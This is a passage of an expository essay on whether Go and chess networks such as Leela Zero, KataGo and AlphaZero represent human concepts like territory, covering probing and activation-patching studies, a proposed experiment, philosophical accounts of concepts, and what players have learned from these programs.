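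The researchers then altered the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. This changed which moves would be legal. If the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, the researchers could conclude that the network used its internal board to make them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats this kind of result as strong evidence that a network uses a representation, because the list of moves the network received stayed the same.

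Finding the right form for a probe can be difficult. Early studies of Othello-GPT looked for linear signals for black and white discs but found none. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Nanda and colleagues succeeded with 64 linear probes, one for each square, by looking for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. Similarly, a failed search for "Black's territory" in a Go network might mean only that the network records territory from the point of view of the player to move.

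In 2023 a researcher studied how Leela Zero handles ladders by changing its activations. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty, and the group runs diagonally until it reaches the edge of the board and dies. A friendly stone in the group's path, called a ladder breaker, lets it escape. The researcher made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except that one had a breaker. Leela Zero's policy output gave the attacker's next move a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

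The researcher then ran the network on a board without a breaker, but copied in some of the activations from the matching board that had one. Copying a single grid of activations in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect on a logarithmic scale, enough to lower the typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important grid produced only 15.7%.

But when the researcher moved a stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the grid's activations hardly changed, so it wasn't a general ladder detector. The activations seemed to record whether a stone lay in a certain direction, and other parts of the network determined whether that mattered. A signal that appears to represent territory could also represent something narrower.

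The same study examined how Leela Zero evaluates positions. Near the end of its calculation, the network combines its 256 grids into one, with a single number for each point on the board, and works out the chance of winning from that. The researcher found that this grid stores evidence for and against the player in two interleaved checkerboard patterns. These don't look like a map of territory, although this would be a natural place for one. Earlier layers could still contain an estimate of territory, which the researcher suggested looking for but had not tried to find.

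KataGo's developer thought that Leela Zero almost certainly computes something that closely follows territory, perhaps adjusted for how certain each area is. He is well placed to judge, but this was an expectation, not a measurement.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) attributes KataGo's evaluations to the effects of particular combinations of stones. A fairly small number of combinations accounted for the evaluations. This shows which stones matter to an evaluation, but not whether they matter because of the territory they surround.

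### An experiment on Leela Zero

Researchers could combine these methods to test whether a network that learned only from wins and losses estimates territory and uses the estimate.

Researchers would start with several thousand late positions from games that the network did not train on. For each position, they would need the final owner of every point and the margin with good play. They would get these from an exact solver where possible, and otherwise from a strong program playing the position out many times. The set should include many dead stones and many areas that look enclosed but are open to invasion, so that a probe can't predict ownership from the outlines alone.

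They would then fit a linear probe at each layer, using the same weights for every point, and compare it with probes of the raw board and of an untrained network. If *pᵢ* is the probe's estimate of the chance that the player to move will own point *i*, the estimated margin is

*M* = Σ (2*pᵢ* − 1) + *k*,

where the sum covers all 361 points and *k* is 7.5 for White and −7.5 for Black.

An accurate *M* could partly reflect the chance of winning, which the network computes anyway. To test for this, the researchers could compare positions in which the network gives White a 98% chance of winning but White leads by 0.5 points in some and 8.5 in others. If *M* distinguishes the two groups, the network holds information about the margin beyond its estimate of the chance of winning.

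The margin may be harder to find than ownership. Leela Zero's input encodes who receives komi as grids that contain only zeros or ones, and people have tried values in between to imitate a smaller komi. KataGo's developer recalled that some smaller networks gave sensible evaluations with these values, while some larger ones gave nonsense. A network that worked out the margin and then added komi should cope better, even though it had never trained on such inputs.

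The next step is to change the estimate. Replacing the activations *h* at a point with

*h*′ = *h* + (*a* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

raises *w* · *h* by exactly *a*. With a large enough negative *a*, the probe will report that a point White was going to own now belongs to Black. The later layers then continue from the altered activations.

Suppose it is White's turn and White leads by 0.5 points. Giving one of White's points on the board to Black would put White behind by 1.5, so a network that uses the estimate should sharply lower White's chance of winning. If White leads by 20.5, the same change should make almost no difference. Random changes of the same size to the activations would show whether the network was responding to territory or to any disturbance. The researchers should also copy activations from real boards, as in the ladder study, because artificial changes can produce combinations that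 never occur in play.

Researchers could test whether the network uses its estimate of territory to choose moves. They would set up a close endgame with two plays left, one deciding three points of the board and the other deciding two. If only the larger play wins, the network should prefer it. The researchers would then alter the activations so that the three points appear to be White's whoever moves next. If the network uses the estimate, it should switch to the smaller play. To test the full program, they would make the same change in every position of its search where the three points were still unsettled.

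| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than on the raw board or an untrained network | The network has no simple estimate of territory |
| The probe succeeds, but changing the estimate has no effect | The network represents territory but does not use it, or uses another copy of the information |
| Changing the estimate alters evaluations and moves in close games but not in games that are clearly won | The network uses territory to judge who will win but does not value extra points |

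As a final test, the researchers could try to prevent slack moves by using *M* to choose between moves with almost the same value, without changing the network. For example, they could add 0.001 × *M* to each move's value. A move with a value of 0.9990 and a margin of 4.5 would then beat one with a value of 0.9992 and a margin of 2.5. If Leela Zero then stopped giving up points, its network must already have contained the information about territory needed to avoid slack moves.

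## What it would mean to win without human concepts

If researchers ran this experiment and found an estimate of territory that changed Leela Zero's moves in close games, people could still disagree about whether the program had a concept of territory. Philosophers disagree about what having a concept requires. Some require only that a thinker can tell the relevant cases apart, while others also require the right inferences or the ability to use the concept in new thoughts.

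### Telling territory from other points

On the least demanding account, people have a concept if they can reliably sort the things it applies to from the things it doesn't. A child has the concept of a dog if they can pick out dogs, including unfamiliar breeds, and leave out cats.

To sort territory correctly, a player must treat two enclosed areas differently if an invasion would succeed in one and fail in the other, even when their outlines look alike. AlphaGo did not label points, so an observer would have to judge its sorting from its moves. In close games, it should invade vulnerable areas, leave secure ones alone, and defend its own only when necessary. AlphaGo probably did this well, since the professionals it beat would have exploited large mistakes.

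KataGo's failures with ring-shaped groups are classification errors, but it is unclear how many such errors a player can make and still have the concept of territory. People also misjudge whether groups are alive or dead, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know what territory is.

Sorting seems too easy a test on its own. Guessing each point's owner from the nearest stone would pass it in most late positions, even though that method ignores invasions. Sorting also cannot distinguish between two concepts that pick out the same points. Near the end of a game, Black's territory is almost identical to the set of empty points where White can gain nothing by playing, so a network could pass by tracking either.

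### Drawing the right inferences

The philosopher Robert Brandom illustrates this weakness with a parrot that has learned to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot sorts colours correctly, but it doesn't conclude that a red thing is coloured. On inferential accounts such as Brandom's, a thinker has a concept only if they know what justifies applying it and what follows from applying it.

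A player who understands territory can make inferences such as these:

- If a white stone can live inside the area, the area is not Black's territory.
- If White captures the wall around it, Black loses the territory behind the wall.
- If a border moves by one point, the margin changes by two.

AlphaGo's networks contain no sentences, so the closest equivalent is a change in one estimate that causes the right changes in others. The experiment on Leela Zero would test the step from territory to the chance of winning. To test the step from life and death to territory, researchers would also have to change the network's estimate of whether a wall survives, then check whether its estimate of who owns the points behind the wall changes too.

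Brandom himself requires more than this, because he thinks having concepts involves giving and asking for reasons. AlphaGo fails that test, but so do all infants and nonhuman animals. Because the requirement rules out a concept of territory without any evidence about Go, we learn little from it about how AlphaGo evaluates positions.

A milder inferential account has to specify which inferences are required for having the concept of territory. Someone who has only used area scoring may not know that filling in one's own territory loses points under Japanese rules, but surely has the concept. There is no agreed list of required inferences, and whether AlphaGo has the concept may depend on which list is used.

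### Using the concept in new thoughts

Gareth Evans proposed a stricter requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the generality constraint, which says that someone who has the parts of a thought can recombine them. Under this constraint, a player who can think that the corner is White's territory and that the left side is weak must also be able to think that the left side is White's territory and that the corner is weak.

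AlphaGo could meet part of this requirement easily. Its convolutional layers apply the same weights all over the board, so a detector that finds enclosed points in one corner will usually find them in the others.

A player who understands territory can also think about the territory White had ten moves ago, or about who would be ahead with a different komi. If a teacher asked, a strong player could use the same understanding to win by as little as possible or to lose by a few points on purpose. AlphaGo's networks produce only move probabilities and a chance of winning at a komi of 7.5. Anything they compute about territory can affect only those outputs, so even a perfect estimate of territory would fall well short of Evans's constraint.

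Using the estimated margin *M* to prevent slack moves would not change this, because Evans's constraint concerns what the thinker can do with the information, and here the researchers would be the ones using it in a new way.

Evans also held that perception can carry information for which the perceiver has no concept. People can distinguish far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. If AlphaGo's networks do estimate territory, the best description may be that they carry information about territory but AlphaGo lacks the concept in Evans's sense.

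The claim that AlphaGo has no concept of territory could therefore be right by this standard, but not because of its slack moves. A program with the same limited outputs would fail the standard in the same way even if it always took the largest endgame play.

### Whether a Go program knows anything

People have had a similar argument about the word "know". In 2021, *Challenge*, by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, invited others to learn everything the best Go program knows about Go. Anyone who succeeded could say, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent copying its moves. They could also write a new program that played the same way without copying the network's numbers. The 2021 argument about AlphaGo's endgame patterns was one of the replies to *Challenge*.

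The commenter ACrackedPot objected in *Challenge* that Filan was making a category error. On this view, a person who knows something has a model of it and can use that model to simulate its behavior, while a network has only a process that training has adjusted. Losing a training game may do no more than make a connection 1% stronger or weaker. ACrackedPot compared this to moving an arm. People can move their arms, but they don't know how in the sense that would let them build one for someone else.

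Filan replied that the claim seemed false for programs like KataGo, which use tree search to simulate possible continuations. He also saw no reason to be confident that it was true of a network without search. ACrackedPot answered that an internal model would be slow and need a lot of computation, and that programmers use such models to design software that then runs without them.

Filan has the stronger argument about search, because a program that plays out possible moves is using a model of the game in the sense ACrackedPot described. For the network alone, the argument about how much computation a model requires is weak, because Othello-GPT developed an internal board and used it to predict legal moves without being designed to do so.

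Charlie Steiner, in a more modest objection, accepted that networks can know things but thought the word "know" was too imprecise to support an exact demand such as knowing everything a network knows. Even if a network and a person can both know things, it doesn't follow that the person can know what the network knows.

Richard Ngo suggested that to know something is to have a mental model that matches reality fairly well and from which the fact can be extracted fairly easily. By this standard, Ngo thought, a trained network knows a lot about Go, much as a dog knows a lot about running. The procedure that trained the network knows nothing, just as evolution doesn't know what dying is. Filan pointed out that the training program simulates games and determines the winner, so one could easily extract the rules from it. Ngo answered that such a program was too simple to count, and that a looser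 standard would imply that rocks know the laws of physics.

Ngo's definition is useful here because it makes knowledge a matter of degree. Information about territory is easier to extract from a network's activations if a linear probe can read it than if only a more complicated probe can. Researchers can therefore measure how easily the information can be extracted, although the definition sets no threshold for what counts as knowledge.

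### Does the scoring rule make territory unavoidable?

The best reason to think AlphaGo must have some concept of territory is that the player with more area after komi wins. A program that accurately predicts the winner therefore seems to need to keep track of area, even if nobody trained it to.

Let *A* be the number of points Black holds at the end. With a komi of 7.5, Black's margin is

*M* = *A* − (361 − *A*) − 7.5 = 2*A* − 368.5,

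which is positive when *A* is at least 185. If a program could correctly name the winner for every komi, it would have to contain the score. *A* has 362 possible values, from 0 to 361, and someone could find the right one by asking who would win at nine well-chosen values of komi. Each answer would rule out about half of the remaining values.

AlphaGo trained at a single komi, so it needed the sign of *M* but not its size.

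A program can sometimes identify the winner without counting points. Suppose Black has 170 secure points and three groups whose survival is undecided, each worth 15 points to Black if it lives. Black needs 185 points to win, so saving one group is enough. The rule "Black wins if any of these three groups lives" therefore always gives the right winner without adding up any points.

A real network could combine thousands of features that match no human term. In *Challenge*, the commenter interstice suggested that much of a program's knowledge might consist of a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board. The weights might be the ones that best predict winning, and there might be no shorter way to describe them.

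This gap in the argument is real but narrower than it looks, because rules like the one about the three groups soon become too numerous. If 20 areas of equal size are undecided and Black needs ten of them, any of 184,756 different sets of ten would be enough. A network that learned a separate rule for each set would need far more capacity than one that added up 20 numbers and compared the total with a threshold. Training should therefore favour something like addition.

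A program that was right about every position would also have to respond to area, even at a single komi. If White leads by 6.5 points in a settled position and we redraw the borders to give Black one of White's points at a time, White's lead falls to 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and then Black leads by 1.5. The program must change the winner it predicts at the fourth step and no earlier, so someone could work out the original margin by counting the steps.

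But this shows only that the program's answers depend on area. The network doesn't have to calculate the margin when it evaluates the original board, and no real network is right about every position. Even a network that reached the right total could do so by summing small positive and negative contributions from hundreds of overlapping patterns, none of which matches an area that a player would point to.

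The scoring rule makes it likely that a strong network tracks area accurately in close games. It is much weaker evidence that the network divides the board into territories as people do.

### Patterns that confused professionals

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* offers some evidence about what the parts of such a total might look like. The researchers took positions from KataGo's games against itself and chose five black and five white stones in each. They removed these ten stones in every possible combination, giving 1,024 boards per position, and recorded KataGo's evaluation of each board. This evaluation, *v*, is the logarithm of White's odds of winning.

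They then calculated how much each combination of stones contributed beyond the effects of its parts. For two stones *a* and *b*, the basic version of this calculation is

*v*(both) − *v*(only *a*) − *v*(only *b*) + *v*(neither).

The result is zero if the two stones affect the evaluation independently. The researchers also allowed for effects that occur when at least one stone in a set is present.

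They usually needed 100 to 250 combinations to explain the evaluation of one position. Nobody could learn from a list that long, so they looked for smaller sets of stones that appeared in many of the combinations. They marked 50 such sets with guidance from professional players and estimated how much each helped White or Black.

Some of the results made sense to the players. In one position, KataGo gave little value to a white stone because the stones around it already served the same purpose, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Others confused them. In another position, two sets of four stones shared three stones, but one set contributed 1.34 in White's favour and the other 1.71 in Black's. On this scale, the first multiplies White's odds of winning by about 3.8 and the second divides them by about 5.5.

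These patterns may reflect something about Go that people haven't noticed. They may also be a product of the method, because removing stones creates boards that no real game would reach, and KataGo's evaluations of them may be unreliable. The researchers had to correct for evaluations that levelled off when one colour had many more stones than the other. They also did not count how many of the 50 sets confused the players, who were co-authors of the paper. The patterns are therefore only weak evidence that KataGo has concepts people lack.

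### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides better evidence, because researchers have tried to teach people what they found in a network. Much of it was familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and AlphaZero's representations.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". A more mundane possible explanation is that once the network has used a concept to compare moves, its later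 layers may no longer have to keep it in a readable form.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to search for concepts that people did not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that the network stores each one as a direction in its activations, which is also the assumption behind linear probes.

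1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The difference was then likely to come from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from its search. They looked for a short list of weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher total at every step.
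3. They tested whether a network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

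The earlier version of AlphaZero improved more when it studied examples of one concept than when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, which is good evidence that the examples taught it something specific.

Schut and colleagues then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no labels or explanations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

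| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, but the numbers of puzzles imply 9 percentage points. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts once, eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven.

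The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less likely to be influenced in this way. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count trades 9 points of material for 6. But the pawn's advance had weakened Black's king so much that White was better. Without that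 advance, White would have been losing.

Unlike AlphaGo's slack moves, this sacrifice gained something that a player could check by following the continuation, though someone judging by material alone would call it a blunder. AlphaZero also seems to have used ideas that chess players already have, since provoking a weakness and giving up material for a long-term advantage are both standard plans. The combination surprised the grandmasters, as did AlphaZero's choice of when to use it.

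Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Their novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, so an idea that people understood but rarely played would also pass as new. There is stronger evidence that AlphaZero applies familiar ideas in different situations than people do than that it has concepts no person has ever had.

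### When human explanations predict the moves

An explanation can be useful even if it does not describe what happens inside the network. The rule that AlphaGo takes the largest endgame play should predict its moves fairly well when half a point decides the game, and less well when it is ahead by ten points. Someone who also knows that AlphaGo tries only to win, regardless of the margin, can predict when slack moves will become common, though not which ones it will choose.

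One way to test an explanation is to ask people to forecast the program's moves. In *Challenge*, the commenter DirectedEvolution proposed scoring such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. Donald Hobson objected that anyone who could predict every move would play at least as well as the program. Filan replied that he would accept an inexact description if it captured all the relevant details of how the program responds to a given strategy.

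Filan's standard is much more practical. Researchers could give one group of players an explanation based on territory, give another group none, and ask both to predict Leela Zero's late moves. If the explanation improved predictions in close games but worsened them in games that were clearly won, it would describe the program's judgement well but not its aim.

Human explanations are most likely to mislead when they assign the program a motive. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, described the match in an interview with the writer Frank Lantz. KataGo opened the first game with a strange move. Shin took this to mean that it would try to exploit him rather than play the best moves it could find. He played too defensively, then felt forced to play too aggressively, and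 lost.

Morse also suspected KataGo was using a special mode for weaker opponents. But he later said some of its features for handicap games had been off or less aggressive than usual, so Shin may have been reacting to a plan KataGo didn't have. KataGo also had no information that its opponent was human.

That helped Shin in the second game. KataGo steered into one of the most complicated corner sequences in Go, which would be very hard to play correctly at first sight, but Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to it. Knowing how KataGo chooses moves helped him more than guessing at its intentions, and he won that game and the next.

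### Whether people can learn what the program knows

After AlphaGo Zero appeared, newspapers reported that it had derived thousands of years of human knowledge in three days. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objected that this knowledge was implicit. AlphaGo could not communicate it, and people could extract it only by playing against the program. AlphaGo still cannot communicate what it knows, but the experiment with the grandmasters suggests that people may be able to learn from such a program in other ways.

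How much people can learn from a program depends partly on whether its knowledge has a short description. A commenter called Nisan asked in *Challenge* whether someone could compress a program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals, and was fairly hopeful because a course could leave out the parts of the network that aren't knowledge and rely on concepts professionals already have.

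Tables of solved chess endgames, which interstice also mentioned, show why a short description may not be enough. The rules of chess and a simple procedure generate the whole table, so in one sense it has a short description. But a person cannot carry out the procedure at the board, and the table may contain no general principles to learn instead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that people can still look up whether a given position is won. The answer is useful even to someone who could never learn the whole table.

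Go players use programs in much the same way, consulting them about one position at a time. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think that a player learns most from a program's suggestion when the player could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. More often, the program chooses a move because of its evaluation of the whole board, which is hard to put into human terms. For a strong player, the program's move may be only slightly better each time, and the player may learn nothing from the difference.

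The commenter gjm suggested that people might find it easier to learn from Go programs than from chess programs. Chess programs win mainly by calculating tactics, while more of Go programs' advantage comes from judging positions better, and a person can learn that a certain shape is better than everyone thought.

Morse agrees that KataGo's advantage lies in judging positions. He told Lantz that Shin read out sequences better than KataGo during the match, but then struggled to choose between two very different positions that would both leave him ahead by 7 to 9 points. Morse did not think any person could reliably judge which was better, and if he is right, the most valuable part of KataGo's knowledge is also the hardest to teach.

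Players have nonetheless learned some general lessons. According to Morse, many expected to copy the programs' new opening patterns, but they mainly learned that a player can break off almost any standard sequence if the rest of the board makes another move more urgent. A person can remember that principle but still needs good judgement to know when to apply it.

A player who memorises a program's sequences, as Shin had, needs less of this judgement. But Egri-Nagy and Törmänen warn that a single unexpected move can leave a player who relies on memory unsure how to continue. Jacob Pfau suggested in *Challenge* that explanations should fit the learner. A researcher could find the stage of training at which a program began to choose a better move than a professional would, and show the professional the games from which the program learned it.

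KataGo's estimate of the score has probably helped players more than any method of extracting new concepts. Morse said the estimate made KataGo more useful for study than earlier programs as soon as it appeared, because people judge the game by counting points. A player learns little about what to change from an 85% chance of winning, but can trace an estimated three-point loss to a particular part of the board with a map of who now owns what.

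Shin won the third game by 11.5 points after starting with an advantage that Morse put at about 18.5, so he lost only about 7 points to KataGo over the game. Morse did not believe this meant Shin could play KataGo almost evenly without a handicap, partly because KataGo had not played as aggressively as it should when giving one.
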